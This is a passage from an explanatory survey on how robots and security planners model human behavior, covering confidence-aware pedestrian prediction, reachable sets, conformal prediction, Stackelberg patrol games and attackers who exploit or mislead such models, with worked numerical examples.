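Without a further correction, a long ordinary walk would make the robot far too confident. If it started with equal belief in both values, 100 ordinary steps would reduce the odds of λ = 0 to about 10⁻³⁰, and she would have to veer about 13 times to bring them back to even. Fisac and colleagues avoid this by moving the belief slightly toward equal weights after every step. In the example, moving it 1% of the way each time keeps the belief in λ = 0 from falling below about 1%.

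The robot then predicts where she could be at each future moment, and its planner rejects any path with an estimated collision probability above 1%. For the robot's own motion, the method uses a worst-case limit on how far the robot can stray from its plan. To save time, the planner treats the highest collision probability at any single moment as the probability for the whole path. If a path has a 0.9% risk at each of ten moments, the total could be as high as 9%, but the planner would accept it, so the 1% is a design target rather than a guaranteed limit. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate errs toward optimism and rely on frequent replanning to correct it.

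They tested the method on 48 recorded walks by 16 people, replaying each walk while a simulated drone flew through the same space. They compared it with two robots that kept λ fixed at 0.05 or 10:

- When people walked straight to a known goal, all three performed about equally well.
- When people had to avoid a spill that the robot didn't know about, the robot that inferred λ kept a larger distance and also arrived sooner.
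- When people walked to a goal missing from the model, the distances were similar, but the robot that inferred λ was several seconds faster.

The two fixed values are extremes, so the test doesn't show whether inferring λ is better than choosing a sensible value in between. The recorded people also couldn't react to the drone.

### Treating all likely actions alike

A predictor that multiplies probabilities can assign a negligible probability to a path even when every step is reasonable. If each of ten steps has a probability of 0.3, the path has a probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁶. A person with a purpose the predictor doesn't account for may still take that path.

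*A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion* (Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2019) avoids this by replacing the probabilities with a set. At each future step, the method allows every action whose probability reaches the cutoff under the robot's current belief. It also computes how each action would change that belief, because the new belief determines which actions are allowed next. The resulting forward reachable set leaves out paths that require an unlikely action.

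In the paper's main example, the robot predicted that a person would head for one of two goals, but she walked straight between them. A Bayesian predictor gave too little probability to the space between the goals, and the robot collided with her. The set-based version covered that space even with a cutoff of 0.2, because walking straight ahead was a fairly likely action for either goal. The full worst-case set would also have been safe but was much larger. Tests with a small wheeled robot and a person confirmed the difference. These were demonstrations, though, and the paper reports no collision rates.

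According to the paper, the set contains everywhere the person can go by likely actions if every action that is likely for her true goal is also likely under the robot's belief, even if that belief is otherwise quite inaccurate. Raising the cutoff for what counts as likely makes the set smaller, but too high a cutoff makes it overly optimistic.

Tian and colleagues used the same idea to limit the adversary in their backward reachability game between two cars. Their model assumes that the driver either leads, expecting the robot to make room, or follows, making room for the robot. The robot updates its belief about the driver's role and λ together. It discards any future path for the driver with a probability of 0.001 or less, then guards against the range of steering and acceleration in the remaining paths. If the driver's behavior fits neither role, the belief shifts to a low λ and the range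 grows back toward the full worst case.

These are the average override scores with the full set and with the restricted one:

| Simulated driver | Roundabout, full set | Roundabout, restricted set | Highway, full set | Highway, restricted set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the model | 23.3 | 4.7 | 28.3 | 9.2 |
| Follows it with errors | 29.8 | 7.3 | 43.2 | 17.4 |
| Distracted | 42.1 | 41.7 | 64.8 | 62.3 |

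The restricted set removed most of the unnecessary interventions with cooperative drivers, but with distracted drivers, who held their controls constant, interventions were almost as frequent as with the full set. There were no collisions in the 120 interactions with the restricted set, but by the 3/n rule the true collision rate could still be as high as 2.5%.

Two further tests each removed one part of the method. When the robot inferred the driver's role but not λ, it collided with distracted drivers in 25% of interactions. When it inferred λ but assumed that drivers ignore the robot, it had no collisions but intervened about as often as with the full set.

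In the recorded traffic, drivers entered the restricted unsafe set less often than the full one. The restricted set was also larger, on average, than the smallest set the approach allows, which Tian and colleagues take as evidence that it preserved safety. An average can't establish that, because a set that is larger than necessary most of the time may still be too small when a driver swerves.

### Updating the set fast enough

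Whenever the belief changes, the robot needs a new reachable set, and computing one can take too long. Tian and colleagues computed a collection of sets in advance and looked up the right one. Nakamura and Bansal (2022), in *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*, treat the limits on steering and acceleration as extra variables in the reachability problem, so a single calculation covers every combination of limits. The problem then has 14 variables, and grid methods can usually handle only about six, so they trained a neural network to approximate the solution. Checking a path for collisions then took about 4 milliseconds. Because the solution is approximate, the result is a proof only if there is also a bound on the network's error.

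They tested this on two recorded scenes in which a standard neural network predicted a driver's behavior poorly. In both, the self-driving car approaches an intersection at 21 m/s. The table gives its distance from the stop line when it detects a possible collision.

| What the other driver does | Prediction taken at face value | Prediction widened when confidence falls |
|---|---|---|
| Makes a U-turn from the far lane | 10.5 m | 52.5 m |
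| Drives past a stop sign | 5.8 m | 47.8 m |

Braking at 10 m/s², the car needs 22 m to stop. It therefore crashed in both scenes when it relied on the prediction and stopped in time when it didn't.

Nakamura and Bansal chose these scenes because the predictor was likely to fail in them, and they adjusted the method's lowest confidence level by hand until the method worked in both. The results show that widening the set can prevent a crash, but they don't measure how often it would make the car brake unnecessarily.

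The cutoff is also surprisingly tight. For each control, the set covers only the central 7.5% of the predicted distribution. At the lowest confidence, 0.03, the distribution is about 5.8 times wider, but the set still covers only about 41% of the original prediction. This matters less than it seems to, because the calculation lets the driver hold the most extreme allowed control for three seconds, while random deviations would partly cancel out. But a driver who steers steadily beyond the limit can leave the tube.

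### How long does it take to recognize a goal?

A self-driving car is about to turn left across the path of an oncoming car, whose driver may go straight or turn. The self-driving car can guard against both possibilities for the whole maneuver, which is safe but slow. Or it can guard against both for a short time and then against only one, which is safe only if it has recognized the driver's goal by then.

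Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online*, calculate how long a robot car could take, in the worst case, to become confident of another driver's goal. They treat the car's belief about the goal as part of the state and the driver as an adversary who tries to keep the car uncertain. The driver could hide her goal by abandoning it, so they allow her only actions that have a probability of at least 0.27 given her true goal. The car waits until it would be 90% confident of the goal even if the driver had been as ambiguous as this limit allows.

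The simulations compared this waiting time with guarding against both goals throughout and with a fixed wait of 0.33 seconds. A negative distance between the cars means they overlapped.

| Strategy | Initial belief | Distance left to the robot's goal | Closest distance between cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard against both throughout | – | 6.9 m | 0.73 m |
| Commit after 0.33 s | Correct | 5.1 m | 0.19 m |
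| Commit after 0.33 s | Even | 6.1 m | −0.76 m |
| Commit after 0.33 s | Wrong | 5.1 m | −1.55 m |
| Commit after the worst-case time | Correct | 2.3 m | 0.58 m |
| Commit after the worst-case time | Even | 3.4 m | 0.55 m |
| Commit after the worst-case time | Wrong | 5.3 m | 0.54 m |

The car got further when it waited for the calculated time than when it guarded against both goals, and it kept nearly the same distance from the other car. However, these results are averages, with standard deviations of 0.77 to 0.95 m for the strategies that looked safe, so they don't show how many runs ended in a collision.

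The cutoff of 0.27 can also exclude actions that drivers often take. The simulated driver has three steering options, and if their probabilities are 0.48, 0.26 and 0.26, the set contains only the first, although drivers choose one of the others 52% of the time. If drivers had even a 10% chance of taking an excluded action at each step, only 12% of them would stay within the set for all 20 steps of the calculation. The calculated time is therefore a worst case only for drivers who keep to fairly likely actions.

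### Sets drawn from recordings

An engineer can also build the set directly from recorded behavior, without using utilities. An empirical reachable set is the smallest region that contains a chosen share of the recorded paths. Driggs-Campbell and colleagues collected 1,000 lane changes from ten people in simulated traffic and built separate sets for staying in lane and changing lanes. They then checked how many new paths stayed inside those sets.

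| Share of recorded paths in the set | New paths inside, staying in lane | New paths inside, changing lanes |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 98% | 84% |
| 90% | 72% | 68% |
| 80% | 63% | 66% |
| 50% | 31% | 48% |

Leaving out a tenth of the recorded lane changes shrank the set from 89% to 57% of the size of a generic prediction based only on speed. But the smaller set, which was supposed to contain 90% of paths, contained only about 70% of new ones. One likely reason is that the algorithm fits the boundary as tightly as possible to the paths it has seen, so a slightly different path falls outside. It also tends to discard paths with extreme steering first, and those are the ones a safety proof most needs to cover.

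Conformal prediction corrects the first problem by setting the size of the region with recordings that were not used to build the predictor. Suppose an engineer has 999 new recordings and any method for predicting paths. She measures the greatest distance between the predicted and actual path in each recording, sorts these distances, and takes the 900th smallest as her safety margin. If the next person's path comes from the same source as the recordings, its greatest distance from the prediction is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000 distances, so it is within the margin with probability at least 90%.

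This holds for any prediction method and any shape of distribution, an advantage over the Gaussian models that failed on German highways. But a small δ still requires a lot of data. For a δ of 0.001, the engineer has to use the largest of the 999 distances. For a δ of 10⁻⁶, she needs at least 999,999 recordings. With fewer, the margin is infinite and the guarantee is vacuous.

The guaranteed coverage is an average over everybody. If 10% of pedestrians are looking at their phones, a margin can have 90% coverage by covering everyone except them. The engineer can calibrate a separate margin for each group, but then she needs enough recordings of each and a way to tell which group a person belongs to.

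The guarantee also requires future cases to resemble past ones, in the sense that the recordings and the new case are exchangeable (their joint probability is the same in any order). If the share of distracted pedestrians rises to 30%, coverage in the example falls to 70%. The robot can cause such a change itself, because a smaller margin lets it pass closer to people, who may then move differently from those in the recordings.

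### The first surprising act

A robot that uses a person's behavior to update which actions it guards against can react only after she has done something unexpected. In the example of the woman walking to the door, veering had a probability of 0.7% before she did it and 34% afterward. A robot with a cutoff of 1% would therefore not have guarded against veering until she had already veered.

This does little harm if the surprise develops slowly. The driver making a U-turn revealed her intention while the self-driving car was still more than 50 m away. A pedestrian who steps off the curb right in front of a car gives no such warning, and the car updates its estimate of her λ too late.

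Bajcsy and colleagues calculated the shortest time in which a robot could become 90% sure that its model doesn't explain a pedestrian's behavior. In a simulated bookstore, where the robot initially considered the model equally likely to be right or wrong, this time ranged from 0.9 to 2.7 seconds depending on where the pedestrian started. It was longest in cramped corners, where shelves left her few ways to show that she wasn't heading for the door. If she walks toward the robot at 0.6 m/s and the robot moves toward her at 1 m/s, the gap shrinks by 1.5 to 4.4 m in that time. A set with a low cutoff would start to widen before the robot was 90% sure. The simulated robot observed her only about twice a second, and more frequent observations could shorten the delay, but only if her movements contain enough information.

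Faster computers can reduce the rest of the delay. In *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) ran a version of Fisac and colleagues' method on a graphics processor. Predicting one person's next ten steps took 8 milliseconds, about 300 times faster than a basic program on an ordinary processor and about 29 times faster than a compiled one. They then had a robot navigate among up to five people in a 9.6 by 5.4 m room, at up to 1.1 m/s.

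Lu and colleagues report near misses, but not how many, and attribute them to tracking errors and mismatches between the model and real behavior. The robot had at first been too cautious because the predictions for several people filled most of the room, so they gave fast movement a near-zero probability whenever the camera classified a person as standing still. This frees up space, but the predictions no longer allow for a standing person suddenly walking off, which is common in a busy room.

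A safer design would guard against every possible action during the time the robot needs to detect an unexpected action and stop, and use the behavioral model only beyond that time. This barely restricts a slow delivery robot, because it can stop almost at once. A car traveling at 15 m/s needs about two seconds, and a person walking at 2 m/s can cover 4 m in that time. Many sidewalks are closer to traffic than that, so the car's engineers have to make it slow down or accept some risk that a pedestrian steps out without warning. They again need the probability of a rare act to estimate that risk.

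## Which defenses worked better against human attackers in experiments?

Assumptions about attackers are easier to test than assumptions about rare mistakes in traffic. A volunteer playing an attacker has to choose a target in every game, so an experiment with a few dozen people can show whether a defense based on a behavioral model works better than a worst-case defense.

Researchers run these tests with Stackelberg security games. A defender commits to a random schedule for a limited number of guards. An attacker learns how often each target is guarded, but not where the guards will be on a given day, and picks one target. *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2010) reports that police at Los Angeles International Airport have scheduled patrols with such a game since August 2007.

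If target i has a guard with probability xᵢ, an attack on it gives the two players average payoffs of

attacker: xᵢ × (his penalty if caught) + (1 − xᵢ) × (his reward if not)

defender: xᵢ × (her reward for catching him) + (1 − xᵢ) × (her loss if she doesn't).

### Two gates and one guard

Suppose one guard has to protect two gates. Catching the attacker is worth 1 to the defender and −1 to him at either gate. A successful attack on gate A is worth 5 to him and −2 to her, and one on gate B is worth 3 to him and −8 to her. If the guard stands at A with probability x and otherwise at B, the average payoffs are

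| | Attacker | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on A | 5 − 6x | 3x − 2 |
| Attack on B | 4x − 1 | 1 − 9x |

In the simplest plan, the defender assumes that the attacker is perfectly rational. He prefers to attack gate A as long as x is below 0.6, so she raises x to 0.6, where both gates are worth 1.4 to him. The standard solution, called the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, assumes that he breaks this tie in her favor and attacks A, which gives her −0.2. If he attacks B instead, she gets −4.4.

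The maximin strategy makes the defender's worst outcome as good as possible. Here it sets x = 0.25, which gives the defender −1.25 whichever gate the attacker chooses. The perfect-rationality plan does worse than this if more than a quarter of attackers choose B, and an attacker who breaks the tie with a coin toss chooses B half the time.

COBRA, which Pita and colleagues introduced, lies between these two plans. It assumes that the attacker may pick any target whose value to him is within ε of the best, and protects against whichever of these is worst for the defender. With ε = 1, the defender sets x just below 0.5. B is then slightly more than 1 point worse for the attacker than A, so COBRA assumes he won't choose it, and the defender expects −0.5. But an attacker who is willing to give up a little more than 1 point can still choose B, and she then loses 3.5.

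COBRA also allows for attackers who have seen few patrols and believe the guards are spread more evenly than they are. Pita and colleagues tested it with 218 people, who played 2,960 games modeled on the airport. The version with both features did significantly better than the method in use there, which assumed perfectly rational attackers and in some cases lost to simple baselines.

BRQR replaces the cutoff with a quantal response model, in which attackers make a mistake less often the more it lowers their payoff. It then maximizes the defender's average payoff against this model. Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues introduced it in 2011 in *Improving Resource Allocation Strategy against Human Adversaries in Security Games*. With λ = 0.75, the best x for the two gates is about 0.36, and the model predicts that 14% of attackers will choose B.

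### Capping the loss from a mistake

MATCH, which Pita, John and colleagues proposed in 2012 in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, needs no probabilities for the attacker's choices. It assumes that he picks his best target, but limits what the defender can lose if he doesn't. For every target that doesn't always have a guard, the plan must satisfy

defender's extra loss if he picks it ≤ β × what he gives up by picking it.

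Both sides compare that target with the attacker's best one. With β = 1, an attacker who gives up 1 point can cost the defender at most 1 extra point. In the example, A is his best target and the constraint is

(3x − 2) − (1 − 9x) ≤ β × [(5 − 6x) − (4x − 1)],

which simplifies to

x ≤ (3 + 6β) / (12 + 10β).

The defender chooses the largest x this allows. With β = 0, x is 3/12 = 0.25, the maximin strategy. As β grows, x approaches 6/10, the standard equilibrium. Pita and colleagues show that in security games generally, MATCH gives the same worst-case bound as maximin when β = 0 and the standard equilibrium when β is sufficiently large.

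| Plan | Guard at A | Defender's payoff, attack on A | Defender's payoff, attack on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect rationality | 60% | −0.20 | −4.40 |
| COBRA, ε = 1 | 50% | −0.50 | −3.50 |
| MATCH, β = 1 | 41% | −0.77 | −2.68 |
| BRQR, λ = 0.75 | 36% | −0.91 | −2.27 |
| Maximin | 25% | −1.25 | −1.25 |

MATCH caps the defender's loss however often attackers make mistakes, but the cap depends on the attacker's payoffs, because the defender has to know how much the attacker loses from each mistake. Maximin requires only the defender's own payoffs. BRQR requires the attacker's payoffs and λ, and it doesn't cap the defender's loss if its model is wrong.

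### MATCH against BRQR in 104 settings

Pita and colleagues compared MATCH and BRQR in a game with eight gates and three guards. The attackers were 363 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online job site, who played 8,823 games. They saw the payoffs and the chance of meeting a guard at each gate, and could take as long as they liked. Each received $1.50 plus 15 cents for every point they won in a small sample of their games. In two extra games, one gate was obviously best, and the researchers discarded the results of anyone who didn't choose it.

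Earlier studies had used at most ten sets of payoffs. Pita and colleagues used four existing sets and 100 new ones, selected from 1,000 to include cases where the two plans were similar and cases where they were very different. They kept β at 1 and took λ from earlier research.

In the 100 new settings, MATCH did significantly better in 42 and BRQR in 6. In the four older ones, MATCH did significantly better in two, and the other two showed no significant difference. MATCH therefore did at least as well in 98 of the 104 settings, if no significant difference counts as doing as well. But only 25 to 42 people played each setting, so the tests could have missed real differences. If the two methods were equally good, a test at the 5% level would still produce about five significant results in 100 settings, split between them. MATCH's 42 wins are far more than chance would explain, but BRQR's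 six are weak evidence that it is better in any setting.

BRQR probably lost because its model was wrong. A statistical test rejected the predicted pattern of attacks in 83 of the 100 new settings. When the model predicts few attacks on a gate, BRQR leaves that gate almost unguarded, so the defender loses a lot if many people attack it.

A badly chosen λ could also have been the cause, so Pita and colleagues fitted a separate λ for each of 15 settings that MATCH had won. The values ranged from 0.01 to 1.39, although the game and the type of player were the same. Even with the refitted values, when 41 new people played these settings, MATCH was still significantly better in eight, BRQR won none, and the test rejected the refitted model in all 15.

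### A better model reverses the result

Nguyen, Pita and colleagues (2013), in *Modeling Human Adversary Decision Making in Security Games*, suggested that the quantal response model measured utility in the wrong way. The model assumes that people compare targets by average payoff, with some errors, but people who glance at a screen full of numbers may compare them in a simpler way.

The follow-up, Nguyen, Yang and colleagues' *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, therefore replaced the average payoff with a weighted sum. In subjective utility quantal response, an attacker chooses target i with probability proportional to

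exp(w₁ × xᵢ + w₂ × reward + w₃ × penalty).

The researchers estimated the weights from 33 people who had played ten of the earlier games, and got w₁ = −9.85, w₂ = 0.37 and w₃ = 0.15. With these weights, raising the chance of a guard by 10 percentage points makes any gate about 2.7 times less attractive, whatever the stakes. In the old model with λ = 0.76, the same change makes a gate 4.6 times less attractive if the payoffs are 10 and −10, but only 1.2 times less attractive if they are 1 and −1. The new model is odd as a theory of rational choice, because the chance of being caught should matter more when the penalty is larger.

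But it predicted people's choices much better. In 100 of the earlier settings, its predictions were consistent with the attacks 51% of the time, compared with 8% for plain quantal response. Adding the defender's payoffs as two more terms lowered its 51% to 44%.

SU-BRQR is the plan that maximizes the defender's average payoff against this model. Nguyen and colleagues tested it against MATCH in 22 new settings, with at least 45 online workers in each. SU-BRQR did significantly better in 13 of them and significantly worse in one.

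They then made three improved versions of MATCH. The first measured the attacker's sacrifice with the new utility. The second used whichever of 100 β values between 0 and 5 did best against the new behavioral model. The third combined both changes. The table shows all their comparisons with SU-BRQR, including two further experiments. The whole study involved 547 people and 11,102 games.

| Attackers and opposing plan | SU-BRQR better | No significant difference | SU-BRQR worse |
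|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers, MATCH | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Online workers, MATCH with new utility | 8 | 12 | 2 |
| Online workers, MATCH with chosen β | 8 | 12 | 2 |
| Online workers, MATCH with both | 5 | 14 | 3 |
| Intelligence experts, MATCH | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| 24 gates, MATCH | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| 24 gates, MATCH, after refitting SU-BRQR | 11 | 10 | 1 |

Most of SU-BRQR's advantage disappeared once MATCH had the same information about people, and a score of five to three is not a clear win. The better description of the attacker therefore seems to have mattered more than whether the defense averaged over the attacker's mistakes or limited the losses they could cause. Nguyen and colleagues still prefer SU-BRQR, partly because MATCH requires testing many values of β, which takes a lot of computing time in large games.

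SU-BRQR also had an advantage in the first four comparisons because its weights came from data on the same kind of player in the same eight-gate game, while the original MATCH had used no data about people.

### Intelligence experts and larger games

To test whether the weights would work for other people, Nguyen and colleagues had 27 current and former members of an elite Israeli intelligence unit play the same 22 settings. SU-BRQR's average result was better than MATCH's in 11 of them. SU-BRQR did significantly better in only six settings, and MATCH did significantly better in three.

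Even against the experts, SU-BRQR got a better average result than the perfect-rationality plan in all 22 settings, and the difference was significant in 19. Training in intelligence made people somewhat more accurate, but far from perfect. In the plain quantal response model, the experts had a λ of 0.91, compared with 0.77 for the online workers. If one gate was 2 points worse than another, the model predicts that experts would choose it 16% as often as the better gate, and online workers 21% as often.

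In a game with 24 gates and nine guards, SU-BRQR still had an advantage with the old weights, though a smaller one. The researchers then refit the weights to 388 choices from this larger game, which changed w₁ from −9.85 to −15.29. With the new weights, SU-BRQR won 11 settings and lost one. A defender who moves a behavioral model to a new site will probably need new data.

### Planning for a range of attackers

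A defender who doesn't trust one fitted model can plan for several. In *Conquering Adversary Behavioral Uncertainty in Security Games*, Nguyen, Sinha and Tambe keep a single behavioral model but let each target's attractiveness lie anywhere in an interval. The defender chooses the plan with the best worst-case outcome over these intervals. The method is meant for problems such as poaching, where data on attackers are scarce.

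In the two-gate game, suppose each gate's attractiveness could be half or twice what BRQR's model predicts. The best plan then puts the guard at A 26% of the time instead of 36%. That is almost the maximin strategy, so even moderate doubt about a behavioral model can remove most of its effect on the plan.

Gan, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria*, studied COBRA's basic idea, in which the attacker may choose any target that is less than ε worse than his best. They proved that the defender's guaranteed payoff always lies between the maximin value and that of the standard equilibrium, and never rises as ε grows. When both players' payoffs run from 0 to 1 and ε is less than Δ, the guarantee costs her at most

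ε/Δ

compared with the standard equilibrium. Δ measures her influence over the attacker: whichever target she wants him to prefer, she can make it better for him than every other by at least Δ.

If the guard always stands at A, B is 4 points better for the attacker, and if the guard always stands at B, A is 6 points better. The attacker's payoffs span 6 points, so Δ = 4/6. For a mistake of up to 1 point, ε = 1/6 and the bound is 1/4 of the defender's 9-point range, or 2.25 points. The actual loss was only 0.3 points, the difference between −0.2 and −0.5. Finding the best plan can be hard in large games. Gan and colleagues proved that even approximating it closely is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case.

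A defender can avoid large losses from an attacker's mistakes by giving up very little. *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the defender gets 1.1 if the attacker chooses correctly and −99 if he makes a mistake that lowers his own payoff by just 0.1. With λ = 7.6, a value the paper cites from experiments with people, he makes this mistake 32% of the time and her average payoff is about −31. If she instead chooses each of her two actions half the time, she gets 1.0 when he is right and 0.5 when he is wrong, so she gives up only 0.1 against a perfect attacker.

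Wu and colleagues also show that attackers' mistakes help a defender learn what the attackers want. A perfectly rational attacker never chooses the worse of two actions, so his choices don't reveal how strongly he prefers the better one. A noisy attacker chooses the worse action more often when he values the two almost equally, so the defender can estimate the strength of his preference from how often he makes mistakes.

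### How much depends on ties

*Beyond Best Response* (Rahman, Sayed and colleagues, August 2026) examines why plans that assume perfect rationality are so fragile. In its simulation, a defender places decoys in a computer network and an attacker chooses a machine to attack. In the main game, which has 16 machines, the standard equilibrium makes five of them equally attractive to the attacker. It assumes that he picks the one the defender prefers, which gives her a calculated payoff of −76.92. Simulated attackers with quantal responses split their attacks among all five, and she got about −77.45.

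Such ties are common because the defender improves her plan until the attacker is about to switch targets, as she did at x = 0.6 in the two-gate game. A tiny adjustment breaks the tie for a perfect attacker, but a noisy one may still choose the other target. At x = 0.59, A is 0.1 points better for the attacker than B, yet with λ = 0.75 he still attacks B 48% of the time. The defender's average payoff is then about −2.2 instead of the expected −0.23.

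Plans based on quantal response did better than the standard equilibrium plan in all 144 combinations of network, true λ and assumed λ. In the main game, their advantage was only 0.03 to 0.49 points. In a version with different severity scores for the same software flaws, the standard equilibrium plan left nine targets tied and fell about 17 points short of its calculated payoff. The defender's loss from a tie depends on how much the tied targets differ in importance to the defender.

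Rahman and colleagues also report gains of 46% to 175% from a separate test of 25 parameter settings. These percentages are hard to interpret because the payoffs were rescaled for each setting, and a percentage gain depends on where the scale's zero is. A gain of half a point is 50% on a payoff of −1 but less than 1% on a payoff of −77. The researchers call the absolute margins modest.

They then tested the plan for λ = 2 against 18 simulated attackers, including some that didn't follow the quantal response formula. It did better than the standard plan against 12 of them, slightly worse against four and roughly the same against two. The four it did worse against always or often chose the single best target. Planning for six values of λ at once, by average or by worst case, improved the result by at most about 0.1 points. No people took part, so the study shows how sensitive the standard plan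 is to ties, but not how human attackers break them.

### Ports and wildlife parks

PROTECT, which schedules US Coast Guard patrols in the port of Boston, assumes a quantal response attacker. It uses an algorithm from *Computing Optimal Strategy against Quantal Response in Security Games* (Yang, Ordonez and Tambe, 2012). The earlier BRQR algorithm could stop at a plan that wasn't the best, whereas this one can get as close to the best plan as the user wants. Yang and colleagues measured its computing time and the quality of its plans against the modeled attacker.

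The Coast Guard also asked mock attackers to assess the patrols, and they judged PROTECT's schedules a better deterrent than the earlier ones, which people had written by hand. This comparison doesn't show whether MATCH or maximin would have worked better, and actual attacks are too rare to provide that evidence.

Poaching is frequent enough to measure, and in field tests in Uganda, rangers found more snares in areas that a model had rated as risky than in areas it had rated as safe. This supports the model's predictions but doesn't show that patrols based on them reduce poaching. Poachers may move elsewhere, and rangers can only record the snares they find.

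### Paid volunteers and real attackers

The experiments compare the plans fairly, because the same people played against each plan with the same payoffs. They show convincingly that people don't reliably choose the target with the highest average payoff, even with all the numbers in front of them and unlimited time.

Real attackers rarely have those numbers. They have to estimate how often guards are present, and the defender has to guess how much they value each target. Real attackers can also decide not to attack, but the volunteers had to choose a gate, so the experiments couldn't test deterrence, which is often the main purpose of a patrol. A volunteer who chose badly lost at most a small bonus. The intelligence experts knew more about security, but they played the same game and had no more reason to want a particular gate.

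The experiments also measured the defender's average payoff, which is a sensible measure for fare evasion or poaching, where many small losses add up. It is much less informative about a single attack that could kill hundreds of people. If one attacker in 100 would choose a certain gate, there is a 64% chance that none of 45 volunteers chooses it, so a plan that leaves that gate unguarded could still have the best average payoff in the experiment.

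The defender can also use data from frequent offenses to refit her model. A transit agency can quickly collect 388 cases of fare evasion, but no airport will ever observe 388 attacks. An airport therefore has more reason to use maximin, or MATCH with a low β, even though SU-BRQR did better on average in the laboratory.

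## What happens when someone knows the model and acts against it?

The volunteers in the gate experiments knew how often each gate had a guard, but not that some of the plans relied on a model of their mistakes. A real attacker may find that out and use it.

The collision probability of 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ at the curb assumes that people act independently. If two people agree to step out together, the car hits somebody with probability 1. The calculation is still correct for the distribution it describes, but these two people are not random draws from that distribution. They may have chosen to step out together because the car doesn't guard against it.

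A claim about the real street therefore has to include how often people do this. If such a pair is waiting on one in 10,000 passes, the collision probability rises to about 1.45 × 10⁻⁴, more than three times the original figure. Past recordings are a poor guide to that frequency, which can rise suddenly if a video of the trick spreads. A divergence ball doesn't help either, because it would need a radius of 10 to include a model in which a collision is certain. A radius of 0.01 was already too large to prove that the collision probability is below a small threshold.

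An attacker who knows a behavioral model can exploit it by acting against its predictions at the decisive moment. The attacker can also feed it misleading data beforehand, so that the defender prepares for the wrong behavior.

### Odd driving and odd Go

Self-driving cars often use neural networks to predict where nearby vehicles will go. In 2022, researchers searched for slight changes to a vehicle's recent path that would increase the networks' prediction errors as much as possible. The average error more than doubled, although the altered paths were still physically possible to drive. A driver who followed one could make a self-driving car wrongly predict a maneuver and brake hard. Smoothing the observed paths and training on altered ones reduced the errors but did not eliminate them.

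In a more striking example from around the same time, another group trained Go programs solely to beat KataGo, a program far stronger than any human. The attacking programs won almost all their games against it but played so badly otherwise that amateurs could beat them. Their best-known trick was to let KataGo form a ring of stones and then surround the ring, which KataGo did not detect until it was too late. KataGo had learned by playing against itself, and such positions rarely arise between good players. A human amateur who studied the trick also used it to beat strong programs.

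By 2024, researchers had tried training KataGo on these positions, alternating many rounds of attack and retraining, and using a different type of network. Some defenses stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three defenses. Current programs may do better, but an excellent record against ordinary opponents was no evidence of safety against someone looking for a weakness, even in a game with fixed rules and no hidden information.

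### Lying to a defender who learns

A defender who doesn't know what an attacker wants can try different patrols and watch which target he chooses. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) shows how the attacker can take advantage of this. In its example, one guard protects targets A and B. The defender loses 1 if an attack on either target succeeds and nothing if it fails. The attacker gets 3 for a success at A, 1 for a success at B and 0 for a failure.

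If he always attacks the target that is better for him, she learns these values and puts the guard at A three quarters of the time. Both targets are then worth 0.75 to him. By the usual tie-breaking assumption, he attacks A, which costs her 0.25 on average. Suppose he instead acts as though A were worth only 1 to him. She then splits the guard's time equally, and he attacks A for an average of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. The lie doubles both his payoff and her loss. She cannot detect it by collecting more data as long as he keeps behaving like someone who values the targets equally.

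The equal split is also the defender's maximin strategy, which she could have worked out without any data. Gan and colleagues prove that if the attacker can imitate any type, meaning any set of payoffs under which he prefers success to failure, then at least one of his best lies leads her to play maximin. If her maximin strategy guards every target some of the time but none all the time, every best lie has this effect. One such lie is to pretend that the game is zero-sum, so that he gains whatever she loses.

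In the proof, whatever the attacker pretends, the defender won't accept less than her maximin payoff at the target she expects him to attack, because she could get that much by playing maximin. This sets a minimum for how often she guards that target. When maximin guards every target part of the time, it guards each one at exactly this minimum. He can then attack the target he really prefers under the weakest protection that any lie could get him.

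In the two-gate game from the patrol experiments, an honest attacker gets 1.4 and the defender loses 0.2. If he pretends that the game is zero-sum, she guards gate A only 25% of the time. He then attacks A and gets 3.5, and she loses 1.25.

The defender gains nothing by learning against such an attacker. But the attacker has to keep up the pretense while the defender learns, and still be around later to benefit. An organized poaching ring might do that, but a fare dodger has no reason to pick a worse station today so that the transit agency puts its inspectors in the wrong places next year.

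Gan and colleagues assume that the attacker keeps acting as the type he imitates. If he can drop the pretense, a defender who learns from his behavior can do worse than one who plays maximin. In the two-gate game, he could attack gate B repeatedly, even when it is guarded, until the defender guards only B. If he then attacks A once, he gains 5 and she loses 2.

### Making honesty pay

Gan and colleagues propose that the defender commit in advance to a policy, a rule for what she will do for each type she might learn. In their example, she could guard B 49% of the time instead of 50% whenever the data suggest that the attacker values the targets equally. Someone who really did would then attack B, so the liar has to attack B too to keep up the pretence. He gets 0.51, less than the 0.75 he would have got by being honest.

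One such correction is not enough, because the attacker could act as though A were worth 1.01 and get almost the same equal split without triggering it. Guarding B one percentage point less often in every plan would be worse, because an honest attacker would then face a guard 75% of the time at A and 24% at B. He would slightly prefer B, and the defender would lose 0.76 instead of 0.25.

The defender therefore has to choose her responses to all attacker types together. For a finite list of types, Gan and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm that finds the best policy. They judge a policy by the worst ratio between what the defender gets and what she would get from an honest attacker. Under the best policy, every type of attacker does best by being honest.

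When the list is infinite or unknown, they suggest making the outcome less predictable. If several targets are equally attractive to the attacker type the defender has learned, she steers him to one of them at random by slightly reducing its protection. She uses the quantal response formula to favor the targets where an attack harms her least. Only a lying attacker cares which target it is. In the example, this reduces the liar's payoff from 1.5 to 1.0, which is still more than he gets by being honest.

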